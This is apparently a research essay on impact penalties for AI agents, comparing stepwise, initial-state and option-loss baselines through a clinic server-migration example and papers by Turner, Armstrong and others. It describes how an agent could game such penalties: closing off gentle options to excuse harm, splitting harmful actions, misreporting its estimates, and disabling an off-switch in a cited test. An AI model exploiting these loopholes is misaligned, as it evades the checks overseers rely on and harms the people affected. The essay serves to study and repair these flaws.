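| Side effect to avoid | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise, no rollouts | Stepwise with rollouts |
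|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a pacing person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The column without rollouts isn't a perfectly clean comparison, because its agent learned by trial and error while the others planned with an exact model of the environment. Turner and colleagues attribute that agent's failure with the off-switch to the delayed effect.

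This is decent evidence that the stepwise baseline avoids interference and undoing the task, at least in tiny worlds built to isolate one fault at a time. But none of the tasks requires the agent to set harm in motion and then prevent it. The crate and box tests most resemble the clinic, since one push permanently destroys options. Even in those tests, the lost options are other places the object could have gone, and the agent's own route to the goal doesn't get harsher.

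### The door and the red light

In the open-door example that turned Krakovna and colleagues against the stepwise baseline, the wind breaks a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With rollouts, the steps go like this:

- **Opening the door.** If the agent opens the door and then does nothing, the vase breaks. If it does nothing at all, the vase survives. So the agent pays for the vase at once.
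- **Walking away.** With the door already open, the vase breaks whether the agent leaves or stands still. Leaving costs nothing extra.
- **Closing the door instead.** This saves the vase, but the agent gets no refund. Turner's penalty counts changes in either direction, so it could even charge the agent for the rescue.

As Lindner and colleagues note, the agent pays once, when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

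In Krakovna's higher-stakes red-light example, an agent has to drive from A to B along a straight road. After it accelerates, the car keeps its speed without any further action. Ahead, the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing.

While the car is parked, the agent compares staying put with accelerating and then doing nothing, which ends in a collision. It is penalized for the collision as soon as it accelerates, even if it intends to brake. Once the car is moving, doing nothing carries it through the light and into the pedestrian, so the agent's own acceleration has made running the light the default. Running it then adds no further penalty, while braking departs from the default and probably does add one. A baseline of inaction from the start keeps the car parked at A and the pedestrian unharmed, so it gives the agent a reason to stop.

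These results don't transfer directly to a rule based on necessary impact. As long as the brakes work, the agent can still reach B by stopping, waiting and driving on, so m(s) stays low and the impact of hitting the pedestrian is far above it. Likewise, the lowest-impact way to the store includes closing the door, so the agent would be penalized for leaving it open, provided that the measure attributes the broken vase to walking away.

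Now suppose the agent has accelerated so hard that it can't stop before the crossing, and there is no way around. Every remaining way of reaching B involves the collision, so m(s) includes it and the charge is zero. The agent might still be able to swerve into a ditch and give up the trip, but that doesn't lower m(s), which counts only ways of finishing. A stepwise inaction baseline can excuse any harm that is already on its way, even if the agent could easily prevent it. The stepwise rule for necessary impact excuses only harm that the agent can no longer avoid without abandoning the task, but that still includes the clinic's outage.

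Inaction rollouts wouldn't solve this for the clinic, because the missing server does no harm while the agent stays idle. The forecasts in Krakovna's reset wouldn't solve it either, for the same reason.

### Small allowances add up

Nobody can measure impact exactly, so a clinic may not want to penalize every small overrun. Suppose it penalizes a step only if its impact exceeds what was necessary by more than 1 point. An agent could then take ten steps that each exceed the necessary impact by 1 point, causing 10 points of excess impact, as much as the outage itself, without any penalty.

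The basic rule has a similar weakness even without a tolerance. Before the first copy, m(s) is 2, and it stays at 2 while the agent does unrelated things. The agent could delete ten old folders, each with an impact of 1, and every deletion would fall within the allowance, because the rule doesn't subtract the impact of earlier deletions.

The agent can even split up the outage. Suppose the clinic has ten systems, and taking each one offline has an impact of 1. While the two copies remain possible, m(s) is 2 until only one system is left, when it drops to 1. No step's impact exceeds m(s), so the agent gets no penalty for shutting everything down in ten commands, but a penalty of 8 for doing it in one.

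*Towards a New Impact Measure* shows that its own penalty doesn't have this fault, since dividing an action into smaller ones can't lower the total penalty. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the change from A to C can't be larger than the change from A to B plus the change from B to C. The simple stepwise rule loses this property because it subtracts a fresh allowance from every step. The clinic could keep a running total instead, but it would then need a record of the agent's actions and a starting point for the count, and one attraction of the stepwise rule was that it needed neither.

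### Recent work

Researchers were still using stepwise comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based six gridworlds on an old Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. Their agent earns a reward for reaching a goal quickly, and smashing vats can shorten the route. A side-effect penalty compares each action with doing nothing for that step, and a separate term rewards actions that help a trapped person.

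In the simplest layout, with nobody trapped, 3.8% of the vats survived when the agent had just the task reward, and 99.5% survived when it also had the side-effect penalty. When a person was trapped in a vat, the agent with this penalty rescued them 0.3% of the time without a reward for helping and 99.8% of the time with one. The penalty, which compares the agent's actions with doing nothing, discouraged smashing vats whether or not it was necessary, so the agent needed a separate reward to smash them when someone needed rescuing.

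In one layout, the agent can also rescue the person in a gentler or a harsher way. A smash breaks every vat next to the agent, and the agent took a longer route to a spot where a smash would break fewer. But the person is already trapped when the episode begins, so the agent never creates the emergency, and Tong and colleagues don't test whether it would close off the gentler route.

A more recent method is much closer to the rule for necessary impact. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weaker AI models score the actions available to a stronger one. The system penalizes an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action, which it chooses anew in each state. They tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with annotations for harm, deception, theft and other violations. These games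 often have no way to do nothing, so the baseline is whichever available action has the fewest violations. The loss they try to control is:

loss = max(0, violations of the chosen action − fewest violations of any available action)

The aim is to avoid penalizing the agent "when no safe choice exists". The comparison has the same form as max(0, i − m(s)), except that it uses the least harmful next action instead of the least harmful way of finishing the game.

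In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. Always taking the baseline action gave a rate of 0% and a reward of 35.0. If these rates are defined the same way as the loss, the 0% counts only avoidable violations, so the baseline player may still have stolen or lied when every option involved doing so.

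An early choice in such a game could lead to a scene where every option is a theft. The theft would then have a loss of zero. It would also loosen the agent's later supervision, because the system adjusts the weight of its penalty after each step:

new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (loss − target)

With a target of 0.10, an avoidable violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, while an unavoidable one lowers it by 0.01, as a harmless action would. Overman and Bayati prove that, given certain assumptions, the average loss will settle at or below the target. The proof covers only the loss as they define it, so an agent could meet the target while moving from one scene without good options to the next. Their agent isn't trained on this loss, so there is no particular reason to think it sought out such scenes, but the results don't separately report violations that its earlier choices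 had made unavoidable.

None of these experiments measures whether an agent removes a gentle way to do its task and then benefits from the higher allowance. Published experiments that do are hard to find. For a first test, it would be enough to build a small gridworld with a slow, harmless route to the goal, a fast, destructive route, and an easy way for the agent to block the harmless one.

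## The case for charging the action that closes an option

Under both rules so far, the clinic's agent can release the spare server without paying anything at that moment. The option-loss charge puts the payment on the release itself:

charge = i + m(s′) − m(s)

As before, i is the impact of an action and s is the state just before it. The state just after it is s′. The charge is i plus any rise from s to s′ in m, the impact that the rest of the task will need. If the action brings the task closer to completion, m falls, and the fall offsets some or all of i.

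| Plan | Step | i | m before | m after | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle way | First copy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | Second copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsh way at once | Outage | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Release, then harsh way | Release of the spare server | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| | Outage | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent is charged 1 for the release itself and 8 for raising m from 2 to 10. It is then charged nothing for the outage, because it has already been charged for making the outage the only way to finish. Some legal writers take a similar view of people who create their own emergencies.

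If the agent can get the server back at an impact of 1, the release raises m only to 3 and is charged 2. Getting the server back is then charged 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, while causing the outage instead is charged 10 + 0 − 3 = 7. So the agent is charged for most of the damage only if it chooses not to get the server back.

Waiting counts as an action too. If the lease on the spare server runs out on Friday and the agent waits until Saturday, m rises from 2 to 10 and the agent receives a penalty of 8. Turner's penalties, by contrast, never apply to doing nothing.

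If m is correct, the charge is never negative. One way to finish from s is to take the action and then continue as gently as possible from s′, for a total impact of i + m(s′). Since m(s) is the smallest total impact of any way to finish from s, it can't exceed i + m(s′). An agent therefore can't use gentle steps to offset the charge for a later harsh one, and the designers don't need a separate rule that treats negative charges as zero.

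### Why the charges add up to the excess

Suppose the agent completes the task in n steps with impacts i₁, …, iₙ, passing through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The charges add up to:

[i₁ + m(s₁) − m(s₀)] + [i₂ + m(s₂) − m(s₁)] + … + [iₙ + m(sₙ) − m(sₙ₋₁)]

Each intermediate value, such as m(s₁), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. This leaves:

i₁ + … + iₙ + m(sₙ) − m(s₀)

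A finished task needs no further impact, so m(sₙ) is 0, and the sum equals the total impact minus m(s₀).

The proof assumes that the total impact of a run is the sum of the impacts of its steps, and that m is 0 at completion. It also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain, and that the reviewer uses the same value of m for a state when the agent enters it and when the agent leaves it.

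Over a completed run, the agent is therefore charged exactly the same excess as under the initial-state comparison. Only the timing differs, which matters most when the run stays incomplete. An agent that releases the server and then gives up has caused a total impact of 1, below the initial allowance of 2. The option-loss rule still charges it 9, and whoever takes over the migration does face an outage.

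*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes how an agent penalized only at the end of a task may be able to avoid or delay the penalty by never finishing. The agent gets an extra reward term when it reaches a final state, based on how well others can expect to do from there. In one version, the term falls if others' prospects are worse than at the start but doesn't rise if they are better. For the basic form of the reward, the paper proves that the best policy does finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is sure to finish. A clinic that penalized its agent only after the migration would need a similar guarantee. Otherwise the agent could release the server, save the rent and avoid the penalty by leaving the migration almost done.

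The charge also counts small harms that the stepwise comparison misses. Deleting an unrelated folder with an impact of 1 leaves m at 2, so the charge is 1, and ten such deletions are charged 10. Splitting the outage into ten commands leaves the total charge at 8, the same as for the single outage. The first eight commands are charged 1 each because the gentle way still sets m at 2. The last two are charged nothing because m drops to 1 and then to 0.

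### The advantage function

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, already has a quantity of this form, called the advantage. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than a reference choice in the same state. The primary source is Baird's *Advantage Updating* (1993), a technical report for the US Air Force. Dayan and Singh (1995), in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits*, credit Baird with the name and Werbos (1991) with the earlier point that improving a policy should require only the relative merits of actions.

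Baird compares each action with the best one available. For a time step of length 1, his definition is:

A*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[V*(s′)] − V*(s)

R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and V*(s) is the reward an agent can expect from s if it acts as well as possible from then on. E[…] is the probability-weighted average over possible next states. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage.

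If we treat impact as a negative reward, so that R = −i and V* = −m, and apply no discount (γ = 1), then the advantage when the next state is certain is −i − m(s′) + m(s). This is the negative of the option-loss charge.

Many later methods use a different reference choice. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024), for example, defines the advantage relative to the average result of following a given policy. If that policy is the agent's own and the agent always releases spare servers, the release has an advantage of 0. The necessary impact is the minimum over all ways of finishing, including ones the agent never uses, so doing something harmful habitually doesn't reduce the charge for it. Designers who reuse standard code for advantages would need to check that it computes Baird's version.

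### When the server fails by accident

To allow for chance, the agent pays according to the average necessary impact that its action leads to:

charge = i + E[m(s′)] − m(s)

Suppose the spare server has a 0.1 probability of breaking down right after the first copy, which would leave the outage as the only option. After the first copy, m is then 1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so its average is 1.9. Adding the impact of the first copy gives m(s₀) = 2.9.

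| What happens | Total impact | Excess over m(s₀) | Option-loss charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes both copies | 2 | −0.9 | 0, then 0 |
| The server fails after the first copy, and the agent causes the outage | 11 | 8.1 | 0, then 0 |
| The agent releases the server, then causes the outage | 11 | 8.1 | 8.1, then 0 |

The charge for the first copy is 1 + 1.9 − 2.9 = 0, whatever happens to the server afterwards. If the server fails, the charge for the outage is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. A blameless agent therefore incurs no charge at any step.

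Under the initial-state comparison, the same agent receives a penalty of 8.1 if the server fails and −0.9 if it doesn't. These average out to 0, since 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.9 × 0.9, so an agent that cares only about its average penalty would be indifferent. But a reviewer who sees a single run with an excess of 8.1 can't tell from that figure whether the server broke or the agent released it.

The average is 0 only if the agent gets the credit of 0.9 in the lucky runs. If designers treat a negative excess as zero, the agent loses that credit, and a careful agent then has an expected penalty of 0.81 for attempting the migration. With a high enough penalty weight, the agent would choose to do nothing, a problem the option-loss charge doesn't create.

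Once chance enters, the charges in a particular run no longer add up to its excess. Pan and Schölkopf work out the missing part for ordinary rewards. They treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second agent, called nature, and calculate an advantage for its moves as well. They call the agent's part of the result skill and nature's part luck. If two people each pick lottery numbers and one wins, both made equally good choices, and the difference between them is luck. In terms of impact, the corresponding equation is:

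total impact = m(s₀) + sum of the charges + sum of the luck terms

Each luck term is the value of m in the state that actually follows, minus the average value the agent could have expected. The equation is 11 = 2.9 + 0 + 8.1 when the server fails and 11 = 2.9 + 8.1 + 0 when the agent releases it.

Recklessness counts as the agent's own contribution. Suppose the agent runs a stress test before making the first copy. The test has no impact by itself, but it raises the probability of a breakdown from 0.1 to 0.5. The necessary impact rises by 3.6 to 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5, and this increase is the charge for the test. The charge is the same whether or not the server breaks.

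The equation needs a boundary between the agent and everything else, and other people complicate that boundary. If a radiology technician takes the spare server, the rise in m counts as luck. If the agent hands it over because radiology asked, the rise comes from the agent's own action, and the agent is charged at least 8. The agent would therefore prefer the technician to take it. This is Turner's scapegoating problem again, and charging the agent earlier doesn't solve it.

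### How Turner protected his unit of impact

The necessary impact is a standard that the agent can change, and *Towards a New Impact Measure* deals with another standard of this kind. Turner's penalty has no natural scale, so he measures it against a small reference action. The designers build a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the unit of impact, and the designers allow the agent a budget of N units:

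scaled penalty = penalty / (N × unit of impact)

The agent earns a score between 0 and 1 on the task, and doing nothing has no penalty, so an action with a scaled penalty above 1 is never worth taking. The agent re-estimates the unit at every step. Suppose N is 10, the unit is 0.01 and an action has a penalty of 0.2. Its scaled penalty is then 2, which rules it out. If the agent could first raise the unit to 0.04, the scaled penalty would fall to 0.5 and the action might become worthwhile.

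Turner adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to raise the unit, which effectively forbids it. The clinic could likewise forbid any action expected to raise m. This would stop the release, but it would treat a rise from 2 to 2.1 like a rise from 2 to 10. Estimates of m also fluctuate, so a ban would rule out a harmless action whenever the estimate happened to rise. The option-loss charge is proportional to the rise, so small errors have little effect.

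He also suggests using the lowest non-zero unit the agent has ever computed, so that a later rise has no effect. To adapt this to the clinic, the reviewer would compare each step with the lowest value of m so far:

charge = max(0, i − lowest m so far)

After the release, m is 10 but the lowest value is still 2, so the penalty for the outage is 8. The penalty would have been the same without the release, so the agent gains nothing by releasing the server first. Unfortunately, an agent whose server burns out before the first copy also gets a penalty of 8. If the server burns out after the first copy, when m has already dropped to 1, the penalty is 9, so the agent's careful progress has increased its penalty for an accident.

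The lowest value suits Turner's purpose better than the clinic's. He wants the unit to be at most the impact of making a paperclip, and if it is too low, the agent is only more cautious than necessary. At the clinic, the necessary impact can rise for good reasons, and the lowest value then describes a migration that nobody can carry out any more.

Turner's remaining safeguard is the record of past penalties, which keeps an unlucky agent from pressing a penalized button indefinitely. He adds these penalties to every plan that involves acting, but not to a plan to do nothing.

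This would change the clinic's case after the release. The outage has an option-loss charge of 0, so the plain rule gives the agent no reason to stop. With Turner's record, any plan to finish the migration would still include the charge of 9 from the release, while stopping would add no charge, so an agent with a high penalty weight would stop. An agent that released the server by mistake would have the same charge on its record, but one in this position only because of an accident would have none.

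*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a version of the penalty with a fixed weight instead of a paperclip unit. The agent can't manipulate this weight because the designers have fixed it. Fixing m in the same way just gives the initial-state comparison.

### Errors in the estimate

Nobody can look up m(s), so a reviewer or the agent has to estimate it before and after every action. Some errors don't affect the total charge, because the intermediate values in the proof cancel even if they are wrong. Suppose the reviewer estimates m after the release as 6 instead of 10. The charge is then 5 for the release and 4 for the outage, which still adds up to 9. The error moves part of the charge from the release to the outage, but over a completed run only an error in m(s₀) changes the total.

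That protection disappears if somebody revises the estimate between two actions. Suppose the agent claims it can copy the records directly, without the spare server, so m will still be 2 after the release. It is charged 1 for the release. The next day it reports that the direct copy doesn't work and that m is 10, so it is charged nothing for the outage. Its total charge is 1 instead of 9, and its behavior looks the same as an honest mistake.

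If the reviewer held the agent to its own figure and charged it 10 − 2 = 8 for the outage, the reviewer would also have to charge it when the spare server really did break. A better check, if the clinic has the records, is to compare the agent's forecasts with the outcomes of many jobs, since one migration is too few to show a pattern. The luck terms average 0 when the probabilities are correct, so if the agent's forecasts of m keep turning out too low after it has closed an option, the clinic has good evidence that it is underestimating the losses, whether or not it means to.

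Even without bad intent, an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated charge will tend to pick actions whose harm it has underestimated. This problem isn't specific to m, since Turner and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that agents in practice also use learned estimates for the values in Turner's penalty. An outside estimator would help here too, but it would have to keep up with every step.

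The charge is also a small difference between numbers that may be large. If a year-long migration has a necessary impact of 500, a 2% error in m is as large as the outage. Dayan and Singh describe the same contrast in a task that penalizes each move, where the advantages of actions may be just −1, 0 or 1, while the values of states range up to the greatest distance from the goal. They suggest that advantages should therefore be easier to represent and perhaps to learn.

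Baird's method stores the advantages separately. In simulations of a simple control problem with noise or short time steps, it learned more than 100,000 times faster than Q-learning, a standard method that stores the total expected reward for each action. So it may make sense to estimate the option-loss charge directly instead of subtracting one estimate of m from another. But Baird's method also has to learn the value of each state, as Dayan and Singh point out, and the clinic would probably still need m.

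As with the initial-state comparison, greater precision doesn't help if nobody has noticed the gentle option. If the reviewer doesn't know about the spare server, m is 10 both before and after the release, so the charge is 1 for the release and 0 for the outage. *Towards a New Impact Measure* borrows the phrase "What You See Is All There Is" for people's habit of ignoring unknown possibilities, and applies it to simple reward-maximizing agents too.

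If the agent finds the missing server before anyone releases it, the estimate drops from 10 to 2, and the formula gives a charge of −8 for the search. The agent shouldn't get credit for this, or it could gain by pretending not to know about gentle options and then discovering them. A correct charge is never negative, so the −8 means the earlier estimate was wrong and the reviewer should correct it.

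### Impact that does not add up

The proof fails if the impact of a run differs from the sum of its steps' impacts. Suppose the clinic measures only the distance between the starting and final states. Deleting the appointment list adds 3 to the distance, and restoring it brings the distance back to 0. If the reviewer counts each step separately as 3, the total is 6, and the reviewer charges the agent for an excess that doesn't appear in the clinic's measure.

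Designers can make the proof valid again by defining a step's impact as the change in distance, so that the restoration counts as −3. But a distance measure gives little weight to temporary harm, such as the day-long outage.

The estimate of m(s₀) and the record of the agent's work also have to use steps of the same size, because dividing an action into smaller steps can raise the total. If the reviewer estimates m(s₀) using whole stages of the migration but records the agent's work command by command, an agent that follows the gentlest plan exactly could still seem to exceed the necessary impact.

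### Losses with several causes

Suppose the clinic has two spare servers, either of which would be enough for the gentle way, and the agent releases both. The first release leaves m at 2 and carries a penalty of 1. The second raises m to 10 and carries a penalty of 9. The total is right for a single agent, but if two agents release one server each, the one that releases the second server receives nearly all of the penalty.

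*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) argues that the advantage can't measure what an action would have contributed if the choices at other steps had been different. It divides the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each action's contribution over every order in which the actions could be added. At the clinic, the first release contributes 0 to the rise in m and the second contributes 8, whichever order they come in. Each release therefore averages 4, and the charge for each would be 5, including its own impact.

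This looks fairer after the fact, but it weakens the deterrent. If releasing a server saves the second agent 6 in rent, a charge of 9 would deter the release but a charge of 5 wouldn't, even though the agent knows this is the last spare. Li and colleagues also compare each action during training with what the same policy would normally do, so the clinic would have to choose a different comparison to avoid excusing an agent that habitually releases servers.

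The chance version already charges more for the first release when a backup has value. Suppose each spare has a 0.1 probability of failing before the migration begins, independently of the other. With two spares, m is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.08. With one, it is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. The first release raises m by 0.72, so the charge for it is 1.72 instead of 1.

### Options for other tasks and other people

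An agent that releases the spare server before anyone asks for the migration receives a penalty of only 1, because there is no necessary impact yet for it to raise. To cover this case, the clinic would have to consider tasks that it hasn't assigned yet.

Turner and colleagues (2022) prove that an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay does best by balancing the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of objectives later. The clinic could do something similar by averaging m over the tasks it might assign. If the probability of a migration is 0.25 and no other likely task needs the spare server, the charge for releasing it is 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.

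Even this average covers only the agent's own future work. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier methods for avoiding side effects, which measure how an action affects the agent's own later abilities but not anyone else's. In their example, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for a whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. Keeping the tool doesn't make the agent's own task harder, so m doesn't rise. Likewise, if the radiology department needs the spare server and the migration doesn't, the loss has to be counted in i, the impact of the release itself.

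## Whether the agent gains by removing its own gentle options

A rule may fail to penalize the release of the spare server without giving the agent any reason to release it. Whether the agent gains depends on its reward as well as its penalty. Suppose the harsh way earns a reward of 20, because it finishes the migration sooner, and the gentle way earns 14. The agent pays a price of 1 for each unit of excess impact. Its reward minus its payments is then:

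| Plan | Initial-state comparison | Option-loss charge | Stepwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Outage at once | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Release, then outage | 20 − 9 = 11 | 20 − 9 = 11 | 20 − 0 = 20 |

The first two columns agree because a finished run's option-loss charges add up to its excess over m(s0). In both, the agent's best plan is the two copies, and its worst plan includes releasing the server. Under the stepwise comparison, the best plan, by 6 points, is to release the server and then cause the outage.

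An agent with no penalty would also choose the outage, but it would have no reason to release the server first. So in this example the stepwise penalty increases total impact from 10 to 11.

### Raising the price

The obvious response to a penalty that fails to deter is to raise it. With a penalty of k per unit of excess, the two copies are still worth 14 and the immediate outage is worth 20 − 8k, so the copies are the better of these two plans when k is above 0.75.

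Under the initial-state and option-loss rules, releasing the server first is worth 20 − 9k, which is less than the immediate outage is worth for every positive k. Under the stepwise rule, releasing it first is worth 20 whatever k is, because k multiplies an excess of zero. That is 8k more than the immediate outage is worth, so raising k increases the advantage of releasing the server first.

Ranking low impact strictly above the task doesn't help either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent with five separate scores, for deference, access to its off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and, ranked last, the task. The scores are weighted so that a lower-ranked one can't outweigh a higher-ranked one. Nayebi's low-impact score is a version of attainable utility preservation. If designers replaced it with the stepwise charge, the two copies would tie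 at zero with the release followed by the outage, and the task reward would break the tie in favour of the outage.

Reducing the agent's reward for releasing the server prevents the release only if the reduction is large enough. If arranging the release takes time and reduces the reward by 7 points, the plan is worth 13 and the agent makes the copies instead. If the reduction is less than 6 points, the agent still releases the server, so it would give up almost 6 points of reward to lose an option.

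This can happen even if the agent doesn't understand the rule. Suppose it learns by trial and error and sometimes releases the server by chance. Those runs can score 20 while its careful runs score 14, and training will reinforce whatever led to the higher score.

### A robot that blocks its own way south

Stuart Armstrong found a similar incentive in penalties that compare an agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. His *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to constrain its own choices later. This is a fault because others can exploit it. At the clinic, a hosting company could charge the agent a fee to remove the spare server.

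His example is a robot in a gridworld that can move north, east, south or west, or do nothing. It earns a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button, which is 8 steps away. A red button, 7 steps away, is used only to measure impact. The penalty is attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal, standing on the red button, which is worth p.

If the robot is n steps from the red button, it could earn pγⁿ towards the auxiliary goal, where γ is the discount factor. A move that changes the distance from n to m therefore carries a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|. Along a stretch where the robot only gets closer or only gets further away, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total penalty depends only on the start and end distances.

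Both routes to the blue button start and end 7 steps from the red button. The short route brings the robot as close as 3 steps to the red button, while the long route, which has 46 steps, takes it as far as 30 steps away.

Suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for n turns, with n greater than 30, and the only drawback is the penalty. To reach the red button, it would have to walk to a point directly north of the button, wait for the block to end, and take three steps south. That takes n + 3 turns instead of 7, so the robot incurs a one-time penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). After that, it can walk the short route without further penalty. Its position no longer affects how soon it could reach the red button, because it would have to wait for the block to end anyway.

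The formulas below are Armstrong's. The figures are illustrative and assume γ = 0.8, r = 4, p = 1 and a block lasting 31 turns.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | rγ⁸ = 0.67 | 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) = 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Long route | rγ⁴⁶ = 0.00 | 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) = 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block south, then short route | rγ⁸ = 0.67 | p(γ⁷ − γ³⁴) = 0.21 | 0.46 |

Armstrong says that blocking beats both routes, and that it also beats staying put if r > p/γ. But the first claim doesn't hold for every γ. If γ is 0.99, the 31-turn block carries a penalty of 0.22 and the short route only 0.08, so the robot would do better to walk past the red button without blocking.

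A shorter block repairs the example. Twelve turns are enough for the robot to walk 8 steps to the blue button and 4 steps back to the point north of the red one, so its position still makes no difference during the walk. The penalty is then p(γ⁷ − γ¹⁵). This is smaller than the short route's penalty for every γ between 0 and 1, because the short route's penalty exceeds it by pγ³(1 − γ⁴)²(2 + γ⁴), which is always positive.

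People usually restrict their future choices because they expect to be tempted. The robot has no such reason, since it was never going to go south. Armstrong describes it as constraining its counterfactual actions, meaning things it could do but wouldn't. Likewise, the clinic's agent prefers the outage and was never going to make the copies, but its allowance stays at 2 as long as it could make them.

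He then shows that fixing the baseline at the start doesn't help the robot's designers. The robot is then compared with one that stays 7 steps from the red button, so the penalty at a distance of n is p|γ⁷ − γⁿ|. The robot would gain by making itself unable to reach the red button in fewer than 7 turns. If that result carried over to the clinic, the initial-state comparison would be no safer than the stepwise one.

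### Why the result does not carry over to m(s0)

Armstrong explained the cause shortly afterwards. An impact penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state b, and may also depend on the set A of actions available to the agent. It can be written as f(μ, A, s, b), where μ is the environment.

Suppose the penalty is calculated without A. If the baseline is fixed from the start, the penalty depends only on the current state. If the baseline restarts at every step, the penalty depends on the current and previous states. Either way, the penalty is an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximizes one gains nothing by shrinking its own set of actions. The robot therefore blocks itself because the penalty includes the best it could do towards the red button, which is an optimization over its possible actions, and not because the baseline restarts.

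The necessary impact, m(s), has the same feature. It is the minimum over all the ways the agent could finish the task, so losing some of them either leaves it unchanged or raises it. Under the stepwise comparison, closing an option therefore never reduces the agent's allowance, and closing the only gentle one always increases it.

The starting figure, m(s0), is also a minimum over the agent's plans, but it stays constant once the task has begun. The other part of the initial-state formula is the total impact so far, which depends only on what the agent has done. The robot's penalty with a fixed baseline is different because only half of it is fixed. The designers still have to calculate how soon the robot could reach the red button from its current position, and the robot can change that time.

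The option-loss charge recomputes m at every step, so the agent gains extra allowance by raising m, but that allowance exactly equals the charge for raising it.

This protection depends on how the clinic measures impact. If it measures impact by what the agent could still attain, as Turner does, the problem returns, because an earlier step can lower the impact of a later one. Suppose the outage has an impact of 10, 5 for the agent losing the use of the clinic's systems and 5 for regaining it. Before the outage, the agent gives up its own logins for two days and keeps only the control that switches the systems off and on. Losing the logins has an impact of 5. The outage then makes no difference to what the agent can do, and the logins come back without the agent doing anything, so the total impact is 5 instead of 10.

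The total is 5 instead of 10, so the excess over m(s0) is 3. With a penalty of 1 per unit of excess, the plan is worth 20 − 3 = 17, which is more than the 14 for the copies, although the patients lose a day of records just as before. A penalty above 2 per unit would deter this trick, so the trick is less serious than the fault in the stepwise rule. The clinic would still do better to measure impact by what happens to patients and staff.

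### When the restriction is part of the world

Armstrong qualifies his own explanation. Instead of removing "south" from the robot's set of actions, one can describe a state in which moving south has the same effect as doing nothing. The set of actions never changes in this description, so the robot counts as time-consistent, but it still puts itself in that state for the same reason.

In a related reply, Rohin Shah said that attainable utility preservation gives the agent a reward that depends on its current state and action, and that agents with such rewards are normally time-consistent. Armstrong's example is an exception because the restriction on the robot's actions lies outside the formal description of the environment. Including it requires a variable that records whether the robot's actions are restricted. The reward then depends on that variable, though intuitively it shouldn't.

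The spare server is part of the clinic, so the restriction is inside the environment from the beginning and Shah's version of the problem applies. Under the stepwise rule, the same outage is worth 12 in a clinic with a spare server and 20 in one without. An agent that maximizes this reward can release the server and still be consistent.

This also explains why an earlier proof gives less protection than it might seem to. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that, as long as the unit of impact stays constant, an agent expects to evaluate a plan later as it does now. But an agent with stable preferences can still want fewer options. Under the stepwise rule, the clinic's agent values the release followed by the outage at 20 beforehand, and after the release it still values the remaining plan at 20. Yet it would give something up to lose the copies, so it fails Armstrong's test.

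Turner agreed that Armstrong had identified a key problem, and thought solving it would bring researchers much closer to dealing with agents that build other agents. He also pointed out that designers sometimes want an agent to restrict itself. If a task would make an agent more capable in general, a penalty may lead it to limit itself to a narrow, specialized improvement.

A clinic would likewise be glad if its agent gave up administrator rights that the migration doesn't need. A ban on self-restriction would prevent this, but the option-loss charge doesn't. Giving up unneeded rights leaves m at 2, so the agent is charged only for the impact of the change itself, which may be close to zero. Giving up the spare server still brings a charge of 9.

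### Checking what each step is for

Turner anticipated such tricks in 2018. His proof that an agent can't reduce its penalty by undoing past actions doesn't cover advance offsetting, in which an agent sets up events that will reduce the penalty for something it plans to do later. Releasing the server is a simple case, because it reduces the penalty for the outage before the outage happens.

His remedy is called intent verification. An agent that is honestly working on a task should take only actions that make the task more attainable than doing nothing would. The designers therefore compare two figures before each action:

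- the best task score the agent could get if it took the action and then pursued the task alone, ignoring impact
- the best task score it could get if it did nothing for one step and then pursued the task alone

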